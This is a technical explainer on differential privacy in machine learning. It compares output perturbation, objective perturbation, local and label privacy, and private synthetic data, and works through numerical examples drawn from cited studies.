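The proof above needs a gradient everywhere, but the hinge loss, which support vector machines normally use, has a kink, so Chaudhuri and colleagues rounded it off. Wu, Fredrikson and colleagues (2015), in *Revisiting Differentially Private Regression*, removed the need for a gradient by comparing the values of the two cost functions instead. For an L-Lipschitz loss they got a limit of 4L/(nλ), twice the one from gradients. Lowy and Razaviyayn (2021), in *Output Perturbation for Differentially Private Convex Optimization with Improved Population Loss Bounds*, later proved 2L/(nλ) for losses with kinks too. They also found a cost function with a sensitivity of L/(nλ), so no general proof could lower their limit by more than a factor of two.

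Wu and colleagues applied output perturbation to linear regression, where the sensitivity is infinite without further restrictions. They added a penalty and also limited the length of w, because the squared error is Lipschitz only within a bounded region. They predicted the right dose of warfarin, a blood thinner, from 14 facts about each of roughly 3,000 patients, including two genetic markers. An earlier private method was too inaccurate even at ε = 5. At ε = 0.2, its mean squared error was 22.57, compared with 1.82 for output perturbation with the best settings. Even at ε = 0.1, output perturbation was nearly as accurate as the non-private model.

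That last result is surprising because, under their noise formula and settings, the noise vector at ε = 0.1 would have an average length of about 4.3, while the model before noise has length at most 1. Short input vectors would reduce the effect, but the result needs replication before anyone relies on it for dosing.

The more accurate private models also made it easier for an attacker who knows a patient's dose and general background to guess a genetic marker. At ε = 0.2, the guess was right 45% of the time with output perturbation and 35% with the earlier method. As with the smoker's insurance premiums, this isn't a breach under the definition of differential privacy, because the model would have learned the link between genes and doses without that patient's data.

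The theorem applies to the exact minimum, but software only gets close to it. The inequality in the proof also shows that the distance to the minimum is at most the length of the gradient divided by λ. On the census data with λ = 10^-2, software that stops when the gradient is shorter than 2 × 10^-7 ends within 0.00002 of the minimum. Runs on two neighbouring datasets can then be at most 0.00004 further apart than the theorem allows, about 1% of the sensitivity of 0.0044.

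Stochastic gradient descent seldom gets that close, but for convex, smooth losses we can use the training steps to limit how far one record moves the parameters. Suppose the software shuffles the records and goes through them in batches of b, so that each record comes up once per pass. By the stability recursion, if the step size η is small enough, the gap between two runs grows only when the changed record comes up. After k passes the gap is at most 2kηL/b, even without a penalty. Xi Wu and others published this approach in 2017. It adds noise once, after training, and leaves the training software unchanged.

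In the earlier example with 50,000 records and 5,000 steps, batches of 50 make five passes over the data. The limit is then 0.0002, the same as for full gradient descent, which computes a thousand times as many gradients. This limit holds for every possible shuffle, not just on average.

Lowy and Razaviyayn extended output perturbation to cost functions that aren't averages over the records. One example is the loss on the worst-predicted record, which a designer might minimise to avoid very bad predictions for anyone. A single record can determine the whole cost, so the limit on the sensitivity is 2L/λ, without the division by n, and more data doesn't reduce the noise.

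Output perturbation can handle a loss that is convex but not strongly convex if we add a penalty and choose its strength λ to balance the harm from the penalty against the harm from the noise. With δ = 0, the bound on the extra training loss is then proportional to √(d/(εn)). Researchers have proved that no private algorithm can guarantee a bound better than one proportional to d/(εn), and that a slower and much more complicated method nearly achieves this. For a problem the size of the census data at ε = 0.1, d/(εn) is 0.023 and its square root is 0.15, so output perturbation's guarantee is more than six times worse, ignoring constants. The gap narrows when the loss is smooth and strongly convex.

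### How much noise prevents reconstruction

The noise vector also determines whether an attacker can recover a whole training record. In *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy*, Cairney-Leeming, Bombari and Mondelli (2026) studied this for linear regression with a penalty, a loss with bounded slope and Gaussian noise added to the parameters. They set the noise using the same sensitivity limit, 2RC/(nλ), where inputs have length at most R and the loss has slope at most C.

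The attacker knows λ, C, and every training record except one. At the exact minimum, the gradients of all the records and the penalty add up to zero. The attacker can therefore calculate the gradients of the known records and the penalty, and what remains is the missing record's gradient, which points along its input x. The noise moves the released parameters slightly off the minimum, so the attacker recovers this direction with some error, and the attack works only if that error is small enough.

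When noise is added to the learned parameters, the privacy budget can be measured by ρ = Δ²/(2s²), where Δ is the sensitivity and s is the standard deviation of the noise. A ρ of about 1 corresponds to ε = 8 at δ = 10^-5. Accurate reconstruction is provably impossible when ρ is much smaller than d, the number of values in the input, provided the attacker starts out knowing little about the record. With enough data and a strong enough penalty, a reconstruction attack succeeds when ρ is much larger than d. Experiments on photographs of elephants and pandas showed the same threshold. A colour image of 64 × 64 pixels has 12,288 values, so its threshold is near ρ = 12,000, or an ε of about 13,000.

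Ordinary budgets are far below that threshold, but a large budget can be unsafe even below it, because an attacker who only wants to know whether a record was in the data can succeed once ρ is much larger than 1. The threshold is also lower for less varied data, falling from d to s if the inputs lie in a subspace with s dimensions, as similar photographs roughly do. If the attacker already knows everything about a patient except one yes-or-no answer, the theorem gives almost no protection, because very little is left to reconstruct.

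### Where the conditions fail

Chaudhuri and colleagues note that their methods don't work with an L1 penalty, λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …), which designers use because it sets many parameters to exactly zero. This penalty has no curvature, so one record can change the solution completely. Suppose 10,000 people have the label "yes", all but Alice have the input (0.5, 0.5), and λ = 0.01. For everyone but Alice, the loss depends only on the sum of the two parameters, and any split of that sum between nonnegative parameters gives the same penalty. If Alice's input is (0.6, 0.5), the best model puts all the weight on the first parameter, and if it is (0.5, 0.6), on the second. In logistic regression that weight is about 7.8, so changing Alice's record moves the solution by about 11, however many other people there are. With the squared penalty, changing one of the 10,000 records can move the solution by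 at most 0.02. Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest that L1 problems may be inherently hard to solve privately.

Neural networks fail the conditions in two ways. The gradient for one layer's weights is multiplied by the weights in other layers, so bounding the inputs doesn't bound the gradient. The loss is also not convex, and a penalty strong enough to make the total cost convex can make the model much worse. In the example with two low points, the cost function curves downwards most sharply at w = 0, where its second derivative is −4. A penalty with λ = 5 therefore makes the total strongly convex and reduces the sensitivity from 2 to at most 0.0002, but it also removes the two low points. With 900 records of +1 and 101 of −1, the best w moves from 1.01 to 0.08, and the original cost rises from −0.08 to 0.98. For a real network, nobody knows how strong the penalty would have to be.

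Output perturbation can handle some non-linear models if the non-linear part doesn't depend on the private data. Kernel methods, for example, classify a new input by comparing it with training records, so they normally publish some of those records as part of the model. Chaudhuri and colleagues replaced the comparisons with random functions chosen without looking at the data, then trained a private linear classifier on the functions' outputs. Similarly, a company can train a neural network on public data and then train only a final yes-or-no layer on the private records. Training that layer is a linear problem, so the sensitivity limit of 2/(nλ) holds if the loss is convex, the penalty is squared, and the layer's inputs are scaled to a length of at most 1.

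## Does adding noise to the cost function avoid the problem?

Adding noise to the cost function largely avoids the problem for convex losses. Objective perturbation adds a random linear term to the cost, minimises the result and releases the minimum with no further noise. Chaudhuri and colleagues proved that this is private without using a limit on how far one record can move the minimum. But their proof requires the loss to be convex, its slope and curvature to have known limits, and the software to find the exact minimum.

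The designer first draws a random vector b, whose density is proportional to exp(−(ε′/2)‖b‖), where ε′ is a little smaller than ε. The software then finds and releases the w that minimises

F(w; D) + (1/n) b·w.

The new term adds the same vector b/n to the gradient everywhere. On the census data at ε = 0.1, this vector has an average length of about 0.05, while the gradient of the average loss can be as long as 1. As the penalty λ gets weaker, the noise in output perturbation grows, but b hardly gets longer until λ is very small.

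### Why the sensitivity drops out

At the minimum of the tilted cost the gradient is zero, so ∇F(w; D) + b/n = 0 and therefore

b = −n∇F(w; D).

For a given dataset, each possible released model w thus comes from exactly one noise vector. To see how much the likelihood of w changes between two neighbouring datasets, we compare the noise vectors b and b′ that would produce it from each. The shared records and the penalty contribute the same gradients at w in both cases, so b and b′ differ only by the difference between the gradients of the two records that are not shared. If every input has length at most 1 and the slope of the loss is at most 1, that difference has length at most 2, and the density of the noise changes by a factor of at most e^ε′.

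With output perturbation, we have to know how far the output moves when one record changes. When we add noise to the cost function instead, we fix the output and work out how much the noise must change to still produce it. That change depends only on the gradients of the records that differ.

The density of w also depends on how the noise vectors spread out when the minimisation turns them into models. Where the cost curves steeply, a wide range of tilts leads to nearly the same model, so the models there are more likely. The determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of the rates at which b changes with w, measures this effect. The penalty contributes nλ to the curvature in every direction, while one record contributes at most β in a single direction, where β is the limit on the second derivative of the loss. Chaudhuri and colleagues showed that replacing a record changes the determinant by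 a factor of at most (1 + β/(nλ))². The total is

ε = ε′ + 2 ln(1 + β/(nλ)),

and the designer must subtract the second term, the slack, from the budget before choosing the noise.

The proof fails without its conditions. In the cost function with two low points, no tilt can make the top of the hump the lowest point, so training can never produce some models, and changing one record can affect whether it can produce a model near the edge of the region of excluded models. At a kink in the loss, a whole range of tilts gives the same model and the curvature is unbounded. If the software stops before the minimum, the gradient isn't zero and the formula for b no longer holds.

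### Curvature in the data resists the tilt

The table shows the error of logistic regression on the census data at ε = 0.1, with the same set-up as before.

| λ | Without noise | Output perturbation | Objective perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-4 | 16.5% | 51.8% | 82.5% |
| 10^-3.5 | 16.9% | 49.3% | 26.9% |
| 10^-3 | 17.6% | 43.1% | 23.7% |
| 10^-2.5 | 19.0% | 31.6% | 21.6% |
| 10^-2 | 23.2% | 24.0% | 23.1% |

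Objective perturbation had a best error of 21.6%, compared with 24.0% for output perturbation and 15.3% without privacy, and so recovered a little over a quarter of the accuracy that output perturbation lost. The support vector machine did better, at 20.5%. On the network-attack data, the best error of logistic regression fell from 3.0% to 1.1%.

The improvement over output perturbation comes from curvature in the data. A tilt b/n moves the minimum by at most ‖b‖/(nλ), about as far as output perturbation moves it, but it moves that far only where the penalty is the only source of curvature. Suppose λ is 0.003 and the data add a curvature of 0.009 in some direction. The same draw of noise then moves the model a quarter as far in that direction as it would under output perturbation, and raises the cost by a sixteenth as much. Output perturbation adds the same noise in every direction, including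 those where a small error raises the cost a lot. If the data add no curvature, the advantage disappears, and the worst-case guarantees of the two methods are very similar.

The slack explains the top row of the table. At λ = 10^-4, nλ is 4.5, and with β = ¼ the slack is 0.108, more than the entire budget of ε = 0.1. The algorithm then adds an extra penalty, which raises λ to about 2.2 × 10^-4, and uses half of ε for the slack. The total penalty is the same for any λ below about 10^-4, which is why Chaudhuri and colleagues report exactly the same error, 82.5%, at 10^-4, 10^-7 and 10^-10. A fault in the experiment seems a more likely cause of this high error than privacy, because the noise is equally likely to point in any direction, so even overwhelming noise should give an error of about 50% on average.

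### Gaussian noise and L1 penalties

Kifer, Smith and Thakurta, in *Private Convex Empirical Risk Minimization and High-dimensional Regression* (2012), replaced b with Gaussian noise, which requires δ above zero. If no record's gradient is longer than L, each coordinate of b has a standard deviation of

L·√(8 ln(2/δ) + 4ε) / ε,

or about 10L at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5. The method also adds a squared penalty of strength at least 2β/(εn). The bound on the extra training loss is then proportional to L‖ŵ‖√(d ln(1/δ))/(εn), where ŵ is the best model without noise. This is better than the bound for the original noise by a factor of roughly √d.

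They also removed the requirement that the penalty be smooth. They approximated a penalty with kinks by a sequence of smooth ones, each of which gives a private algorithm. They then proved that if the outputs converge for every fixed draw of noise, the limit is private too. The same argument covers hard limits on the parameters. These results allow objective perturbation to be used with the L1 penalty, which Chaudhuri and colleagues had suspected was inherently hard to handle privately.

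The L1 case shows how little the method depends on the sensitivity of the minimum. For logistic regression at ε = 1, the added squared penalty has a strength of only 0.5/n. At that strength, the bound on the sensitivity, 2/(nλ), is 4 for any number of records, yet the random tilt needed to hide a record still shrinks in proportion to 1/n. In the earlier example, Alice's record determined which of two parameters received all the weight. The tilt is thousands of times stronger than her record's pull, so in most runs the noise determines this instead. The predictions are barely worse, but which input appears to matter is mostly due to chance.

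When there are far more parameters than records, Kifer and colleagues found that no existing method worked, including their own version of objective perturbation. They proposed choosing the relevant inputs first. One of their algorithms splits the n records into about √n blocks, selects inputs on each block, counts how many blocks selected each input, adds noise to the counts and keeps the inputs with the highest totals. Objective perturbation then fits a model on those inputs alone. For linear regression with s relevant inputs out of d, the number of records needs to grow only slightly faster than s²(ln d)², provided that most blocks would select the same inputs. Objective perturbation is still used for this kind of problem. *Stabilizing Private LASSO under Heterogeneous Covariates via Anisotropic Objective Perturbation* (2026), for example, applies a random linear term to linear regression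 with an L1 penalty.

### Tighter accounting

Redberg, Koskela and Wang, in *Improving the Privacy and Practicality of Objective Perturbation* (2024), followed the privacy loss itself instead of a worst-case limit on it. For a linear model with Gaussian noise of standard deviation s, adding or removing a record with input x gives a privacy loss of at most

−ln(1 − β/(nλ)) + L²/(2s²) + (L/s²)·|b·x|.

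The first term comes from the Jacobian and the other two from the noise density. Only b·x is random, and because x is fixed, b·x is a single Gaussian number however many parameters the model has. This step requires a linear model, where the gradient of a record always points along x. In a general convex model, the direction of the gradient depends on the released w, which depends on b, and the privacy loss can grow with the number of parameters.

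In the dissertation *Noise-adding and beyond*, which includes this work, Redberg (2023) reports that the new analysis makes objective perturbation competitive with DP-SGD on linear models. Objective perturbation also avoids some of the privacy loss from tuning because it has fewer settings to choose than DP-SGD.

### Stopping before the minimum

*Towards Practical Differentially Private Convex Optimization* (Iyengar et al., 2019) extends the method to software that stops just short of the exact minimum, by adding a second, small amount of noise. The length of the remaining gradient limits the distance to the minimum, as it does for output perturbation. For the distance of 0.00002 in the earlier census example, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0002 is enough at ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5. The main protection still comes from the tilt. *Privacy Loss of Noise Perturbation via Concentration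 Analysis of A Product Measure* (2025) replaces the Gaussian noise in this method with a different distribution, and reports higher accuracy for logistic regression on every dataset it tested, for ε between 0.01 and 10.

Watkins and Arora (2026), in *Differential Privacy of Gradient Descent on Perturbed Objectives*, showed that adding noise a second time is unnecessary for some models. They draw the random linear term in the cost function once, run ordinary gradient descent from w = 0 for a fixed number of steps, and release the final w without adding more noise. Their result requires a linear model with a squared penalty and bounded inputs. The slope and curvature of the loss must also have known limits, and the curvature must change gradually, as it does for logistic regression.

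The last step of gradient descent doesn't have a zero gradient, so b can't be read off from it directly. Watkins and Arora proved that after enough steps each final w still comes from only one b, within a region that contains almost all the likely draws. The argument about densities and Jacobians then works as before. Apart from a small term for unlikely draws, their bound is

δ ≤ √(2/π)·(G/s)·exp(−s²(ε − ε₀)²/(2G²)), with ε₀ = G²/(2s²) + ln(1 + β/(nλ)) + c_N.

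Here G is the most that replacing one record can change the gradient of the average loss, s is the standard deviation of the tilt b/n, and c_N is a correction that shrinks geometrically with the number of steps N. The slack is half of what Chaudhuri and colleagues subtracted, because replacing a record removes one record's curvature and adds another's, and only one of those changes can increase the determinant ratio.

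With many steps and negligible slack, s must be about 4.5 times G for ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5. The formula of Kifer and colleagues requires about 10 times the corresponding limit, partly because it reserves half of ε for the slack.

For a problem the size of the census data, with ε = 1 and λ = 10^-4, Watkins and Arora's bound limits the expected rise in cost to about 0.023, compared with a starting cost of 0.69. Without noise, a penalty that weak raises the error by only about one percentage point. However, it makes the computation longer, because the required number of steps is 2(λ + β)/λ times a logarithm. That factor is about 5,000 at λ = 10^-4 and 52 at λ = 10^-2, and every step uses all the records.

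### Losses whose gradients have no limit

In linear regression, the gradient of the squared error is bounded only if the weights w are restricted to a bounded region, and the noise must grow with the size of that region.

*Quadratic Objective Perturbation* (Cortild and Cartis, 2026) requires a known limit on how much any two records' gradients differ at only one point, a public reference point w_c chosen without looking at the data. For example, at w = 0 the gradient of the squared error is −yx, so if inputs and labels are at most 1 in size, the gradients differ by at most 2. The loss must still be convex, with a known limit on its curvature.

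Their method adds two random terms to the total loss:

a·(w − w_c) + (σ²/2)(w − w_c)ᵀW(w − w_c).

The Gaussian vector a tilts the cost, which hides the differences between gradients at w_c. The random matrix W is the product of a d × m matrix of Gaussian numbers and its transpose, with m greater than d + 1. It adds a random amount of upward curvature in every direction, which hides one record's effect on the curvature and makes the minimum unique. Cortild and Cartis proved (ε, δ)-differential privacy for ε below 1, and they allow inexact minimisation if a little noise is also added to the output.

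With exact minimisation, the expected extra total loss is at most

(mσ²/2)‖ŵ − w_c‖² + σ₀²d/(2σ²(m − d − 1)),

where σ₀ is the standard deviation of the tilt. The first term charges for the distance between the best model and the public reference point, and since m exceeds d + 1, it gets more expensive as the number of parameters grows. The method therefore suits small models for which the designer can guess roughly where the answer lies. In tests on linear regression with an L1 penalty, the loss under the ordinary linear tilt rose with the size of the allowed region, and the loss under the quadratic method stayed level.

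### Noise on the coefficients of the cost

Linear regression offers another way to randomise the cost function. Its total squared error is a polynomial in w:

Σ(y_i − w·x_i)² = Σy_i² − 2w·(Σy_i x_i) + wᵀ(Σx_i x_iᵀ)w.

The data enter the cost function only through three sums, and the sensitivity of a sum of bounded terms is easy to calculate. In *Functional Mechanism*, Zhang and colleagues (2012) add Laplace noise to the coefficients and minimise the noisy polynomial. Because the noisy coefficients are already private, the software can minimise the polynomial inaccurately, or many times with different penalties, without further privacy loss. Publishing the noisy sums as summary statistics gives the same protection.

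The accuracy is poor because there are many coefficients. If every input and label is at most 1 in size, replacing one record can change the coefficients by up to 2(d + 1)² in total. In the warfarin study d was 14, so this limit is 450. At ε = 0.2 the Laplace noise therefore has a scale of 2,250, while each sum has only about 3,000 terms of size at most 1. Output perturbation clearly beat this earlier method in that study.

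Gaussian noise grows much more slowly with the number of coefficients, but the noisy polynomial may still have no minimum. With 45,220 records, 105 columns, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, the noise in the matrix Σx_i x_iᵀ can change the curvature by up to about 280 in some directions. The data contribute at most 431 per direction on average, usually concentrated in a few directions. Where the noise subtracts more curvature than the data add, the cost decreases without limit, and the designer has to add a penalty or discard those directions.

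The logistic regression loss isn't a polynomial, so Zhang and colleagues approximate it with a parabola that matches it near a score of zero. The approximation is bad elsewhere. For example, a confident correct prediction with a score of 5 gets a loss of 1.32, the same as a wrong prediction with a score of −1, although its true loss is 0.007. More data doesn't reduce this error.

### Costs that are not convex

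Neel, Roth and colleagues (2019), in *Oracle Efficient Private Non-Convex Optimization*, proved that a random tilt can protect privacy without convexity if the model comes from a list of separate candidates, each at least a distance τ from the others. They first map each candidate to a point on a sphere with one extra dimension, so that all the points have the same length. If noise η makes a certain candidate the best for dataset D, then adding a fixed amount of tilt towards that candidate makes it the best for any neighbouring dataset too. The equal lengths ensure that the extra tilt favours that candidate over all others. It is enough to use Gaussian noise with standard deviation

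7GR²√(ln(1/δ)) / (τε),

where R is the greatest length of any candidate and G is the Lipschitz constant of one record's loss over the candidates.

In the example with two low points, suppose the candidates are w = −1 and w = +1, with c = 0.1 as before, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5. The noise added to the total loss then has a standard deviation of about 1.2. With 501 records of +1 and 500 of −1, the algorithm picks the majority side 53% of the time, so Alice's record stays hidden. It picks the majority side 96% of the time with 511 and 490, and almost always with 900 and 101. Noise added to the minimiser would hide the majority in all three cases.

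The proof assumes that the software always finds the best candidate, but doing so can be NP-hard. If it doesn't, the privacy guarantee no longer holds. Solvers for integer programs, which are optimisation problems with whole-number variables, can certify that an answer is optimal. In earlier work, Neel, Roth and Wu showed how to use these certificates to give a guarantee that holds even when the solver fails.

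Neel and colleagues tested the method on 15,682 records from the census data, half of them high earners. They minimised the number of wrong predictions directly, using whole-number weights, and got substantially better accuracy than logistic regression trained with DP-SGD at the same ε, even though they chose the inputs to suit logistic regression. The solver finished every problem, though some took a long time, and the method was difficult to run with more than 30 columns.

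Their second algorithm allows a continuous range of parameters and only requires the loss to be bounded and Lipschitz. It solves many copies of the problem with different random tilts, averages the solutions and adds Laplace noise to the average. The solutions can be approximate, provided their cost is within a known margin of the lowest possible. The privacy proof doesn't need convexity, but the accuracy proof does, because without it the average of good solutions can be a bad one. In the same example, when the records split almost evenly, about half the solutions are near −1 and half near +1, so their average is near 0, at the top of the hump.

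The limit on how far one record can move the average solution also grows with d², with a constant of 250, so the noise would be overwhelming for a network with a million weights. In any case, nobody has a practical way to certify that a trained network that large is close to the lowest possible cost.

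## What happens if the noise goes into the training data?

If every record is already private when training starts, the sensitivity of the trained model doesn't matter. By the post-processing rule, any model trained on the noisy records is also private, whether it is a logistic regression or a neural network, and the company can retrain on them as often as it likes. The only sensitivity the designer needs is the range of a single record. The model is less accurate, though, because each record needs enough noise to mask it on its own.

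### The price of noise in every record

Suppose 10,000 people each hold a value between 0 and 1, and we want the average at ε = 1. If a trusted company adds Laplace noise to the average, the noise has a scale of 1/(εn) and a standard deviation of about 0.00014. If each person instead adds noise to their own value before sharing it, each person's noise has a scale of 1/ε. Averaging cancels some of this noise, but the remaining standard deviation is about 1.4/(ε√n), or 0.014, which is 100 times as large. Matching the accuracy of the first method would take 100 million people.

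The error from the noise in the records and the sampling error both shrink as 1/√n, so collecting more data doesn't make the noise negligible by comparison. If the values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the noise has the same effect at any n as keeping only one record in 25. At ε = 0.1, it is like keeping one in 2,400.

Researchers call this arrangement the local model. A randomised procedure Q, which each person runs on their own record, must satisfy

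P[Q(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[Q(x′) ∈ S]

for any two possible records x and x′ and any set S of possible reports. The coin-flip survey is an example. Nobody has to trust the company, its staff or its security, because the true records never leave their owners. Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2016), in *Minimax Optimal Procedures for Locally Private Estimation*, give a way to read ε here. Anyone who tries to tell from a report which of two equally likely records produced it must be wrong with probability at least 1/(1 + e^ε), which is 27% at ε = 1.

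Every local method loses some accuracy, not just Laplace noise. In *Local Privacy, Data Processing Inequalities, and Minimax Rates*, Duchi, Jordan and Wainwright (2013) proved limits on what any local method can achieve, and found methods that reach them up to constant factors. For example, when estimating what proportion of people use each of d drugs, the largest error is at least of the order of √(d ln(2d)/(n(e^ε − 1)²)), compared with about √(ln(2d)/n) without privacy. For ten drugs at ε = 0.1, privacy multiplies the number of people needed by about 900. The choice of method still matters, since Duchi and colleagues cut the mean squared error about fivefold compared with plain Laplace noise.

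The same penalty applies to learning a model. *Input Perturbation* (Kang, Tong and colleagues, 2020) lists earlier results, including a bound on the extra training loss of the order of p/(ε√n) for the local model, where p is the number of parameters. With a trusted company, the bound is of the order of p/(εn). For the 45,220 census records, the local bound is about 213 times larger.

Each record in the census data is a vector with 105 columns and length at most 1, so two records can differ by as much as 2. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, the Gaussian formula gives a noise standard deviation of 9.7 in each column. The noise vector is then about 100 times as long as the longest possible record.

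Training on such data runs normally but produces a useless model. In linear regression, noise of variance s² in the inputs adds s²‖w‖² to the expected squared error, which acts as a penalty on large parameters. Here s² is 94 and the data contribute a curvature of at most 1 in any direction, so the penalty shrinks the parameters almost to zero. The company knows s² and could subtract the penalty, but random variation in the noise would still change the curvature by up to about 9. For a neural network, there is no simple correction.

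Some designers weaken the definition instead. Ponomareva and colleagues describe a relaxation that replaces the factor e^ε with e^(ε·d(x, x′)), where d measures how far apart two records are. This suits text. The software adds noise to the list of numbers that represents a word, then substitutes the word closest to the result. This makes it hard to tell which of two similar words someone wrote, but gives much less protection when the words have very different meanings.

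### Sharing the noise among the contributors

If only the final model has to be private, each person can add much less noise. *Differentially Private Empirical Risk Minimization with Input Perturbation* (Fukuchi, Tran and Sakuma, 2017) presents a scheme in which the contributors' noise adds up to the random linear term that objective perturbation adds to the cost. In linear regression, each person sends their input x and the product yx, both with Gaussian noise. The noise in the products sums to the linear term, with the same variance that Kifer and colleagues use. The noise in the inputs adds curvature, which replaces the extra squared penalty. The argument needs a loss that is quadratic in the parameters, with known limits on its slope and curvature.

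Since n people share the noise, each adds noise with only 1/√n of the total standard deviation. The model is (ε, δ)-differentially private, and the bound on its extra loss shrinks as 1/(εn), as it does for objective perturbation. But the records get almost no protection. With 10,000 people, 14 inputs, ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, the noise on each input has a standard deviation of about 0.017, so the company sees the inputs almost exactly.

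In an exact calculation, the local ε grows in proportion to n, and in this example it is above 7,000. Fukuchi and colleagues say that the local guarantee weakens in proportion to √n, which is an underestimate because they use the classical Gaussian formula, and that formula doesn't hold for ε above 1.

They tested the scheme on US census records from 2000, with up to 2.1 million people in the training set. For large n, it was nearly as accurate as objective perturbation and training without privacy, both for linear regression and for a quadratic approximation to logistic regression. However, they set δ to 0.01, about 21,000 times 1/n for the largest training set.

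Kang and colleagues add even less noise, and only to the inputs. Their theorem covers linear models whose loss is Lipschitz and either strongly convex or subject to the Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which requires the gradient to be large wherever the loss is far above its minimum. The noise added to each record has a standard deviation roughly proportional to √T/(εn), where T is the number of training steps.

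That appears to be too little noise. In a single gradient step from w = 0 with 10,000 records, replacing one record can shift the average gradient by 2/n, or 0.0002, times the slope of the loss. If each record has its own noise, averaging reduces the noise by a further factor of 100, to about 0.000003 times the same slope at ε = 1 (taking the unspecified constant in their formula to be 1). This is about 60 times smaller than the shift it has to hide. The description could also mean that all records share one noise vector, but then the noise cancels whenever the two labels are equally common. Their experiments found accuracy close to that of the best methods with a trusted company, but too little noise would also produce that result.

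A safer way to share the noise is to keep the company from seeing individual contributions. In what Ponomareva and colleagues call distributed differential privacy, each person adds a small share of noise to their contribution, such as a gradient, and a cryptographic protocol or a secure hardware chip reveals only the total. With n people, each person adds noise of size about 1/√n, compared with size 1 in the local model.

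| Scheme | What the loss must satisfy | Whom contributors must trust | Error shrinks as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full noise in each record (local model) | Nothing | Nobody | 1/(ε√n) |
| Fukuchi and colleagues | Quadratic, with known limits on slope and curvature | The company, and the other contributors to add their noise | 1/(εn) |
| Kang and colleagues | Lipschitz, and strongly convex or Polyak–Łojasiewicz | The company | 1/(εn)², but the privacy proof is doubtful |
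| Noisy contributions, with only the total revealed | Each contribution has a known maximum size | The protocol or the chip, and enough other contributors | 1/(εn) |

### Noise in the labels only

Sometimes only the label is sensitive. An advertiser may know which advert it showed to each person, but whether that person clicked is private. Label differential privacy defines two datasets as neighbouring if they differ only in one person's label, and treats everything else as public. Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2025) write in *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy* that a designer can leave a sensitive input out of a model, but not the label.

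The simplest method extends the coin-flip survey to more than two answers. With K classes, each person reports their true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1), and otherwise reports one of the other labels at random. Liu and Ding (2026), in *BlockRR*, tested this by training an ordinary neural network on randomised labels from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, after removing many of the images in four of the classes.

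| ε | Labels that stay correct | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23% | 53.7% |
| 2 | 45% | 78.7% |
| 3 | 69% | 87.7% |
| 4 | 86% | 90.4% |
| No privacy | 100% | 92.3% |

At ε = 2 most of the labels are wrong, yet the network classifies nearly four in five test images correctly. The wrong labels are spread evenly over the other nine classes, so the true class is still the most common label among similar images.

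Designers have tried to improve on the plain method by allowing only the most common labels as reports. At ε = 1, this raised overall accuracy on the same data from 53.7% to 54.9%, well within the variation between runs. But accuracy averaged over the ten classes fell from 46.0% to 38.4%, because the network hardly learned the rare classes. Liu and Ding's compromise scored 55.1% overall and 43.3% averaged over the classes. The plain method was the best of the three for someone who cares about the rare classes.

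The same approach covers other kinds of label. *RPWithPrior* (2026) extends it to numerical labels without first sorting them into bins. *Offline and Online KL-Regularized RLHF under Differential Privacy* (2025) applies it to people's choices between two answers from a language model, which developers use to train the model further. Each choice has only two possible labels, so 73% stay correct at ε = 1.

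The benefit of protecting only the labels depends on who adds the noise. *On Theoretical Limits of Learning with Label Differential Privacy* (2025) proves that in the local model, where each person randomises their own data, the error shrinks much faster with n when only the labels need protection than when the inputs do too. This is because people don't have to randomise their long lists of inputs. When a trusted company adds the noise, the best possible rates are the same whether or not the inputs are protected.

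Kalemaj and colleagues measured how much four label-privacy methods leak on CIFAR-10. They trained a second model on separate images and used it to make up a plausible label for each training image. An attacker then saw one of the two labels and had to say whether it was real. The attacker's success rate gives a lower bound on ε. They measured between 0.43 and 0.90 when the stated ε was 1, and about 2 when it was 10. The second figure is barely below the 2.1 to 2.5 they measured for models trained with no privacy. A stronger attack might find more leakage. At ε = 10, the coin-flip method would leave 99.96% of the labels unchanged, so there is little reason to expect it to protect them much.

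Label privacy also does not protect the inputs. A model trained this way on medical scans could memorise a scan, and the guarantee would cover only the diagnosis attached to it.

### Private synthetic data

A trusted company can instead generate artificial records that resemble the real ones, and train on those. If the generator is differentially private, so are the artificial records and every model trained on them. The company then has to bound the sensitivity of the generator rather than that of the trained model, which is often easy for tabular data.

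Suppose the data have 14 columns with a few possible values each. For each of the 91 pairs of columns, the company can count how many people have each combination of values. Replacing one person can change two counts in each table by 1, so the sensitivity of all 91 tables together is √182, or about 13.5. At ε = 1 and δ = 10^-5, each count needs Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 65, which is small next to a count in the thousands but larger than a count of 50. The company then fits a probability model to the noisy counts and draws artificial people from it. The artificial data won't reproduce a pattern that appears only when three columns are combined.

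The generator can also be a neural network, but then its sensitivity is unknown, so the designer faces the original problem again with a model that is harder to train. Ponomareva and colleagues cite a 2021 benchmark on tabular data in which count-based methods generally led to more accurate models than neural network methods. Private generation of text, images and audio was still at an early stage when they wrote in 2023.

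Artificial records are not private just because they are artificial. A generator trained without noise can reproduce a real person's record exactly.

### Why scrambling is not a guarantee

Some schemes disguise the training data with no proven limit on what the disguised data reveals. The best known is InstaHide, which researchers at Princeton and elsewhere proposed in 2020. It blends each private photograph with several others and then flips the signs of randomly chosen pixel values. People can't recognise the result, but a network can still learn from it with a modest loss of accuracy. The designers published a set of scrambled images as a challenge. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues soon reconstructed recognisable versions of the originals, partly by working out which scrambled images contained the same photograph.

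InstaHide could not have satisfied the definition of differential privacy. Flipping a sign doesn't change the size of a pixel value, so a given photograph can produce only certain scrambled images, and another photograph almost never produces the same ones. The ratio of probabilities that e^ε has to limit is therefore infinite. The coin-flip survey satisfies the definition because every true answer can lead to every report.

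Scrambling may still make attacks harder, and if a scrambling method survived several years of attacks, that would be some evidence in its favour. But that evidence covers only the attacks people have tried, and someone who publishes scrambled data can't withdraw the copies other people hold once a better attack appears.

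## How does clipping each gradient get round the unknown sensitivity?

Differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD) limits how far one record can move the model in each training step, so it doesn't require a bound on how far that record can move the final model. At every step, it shrinks each record's gradient if it is too long, then adds noise matched to the limit. Composition rules combine the privacy losses of the steps into a total for the whole run. This works for any model trained by gradient descent, and most private deep learning relies on it.

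### One step of DP-SGD

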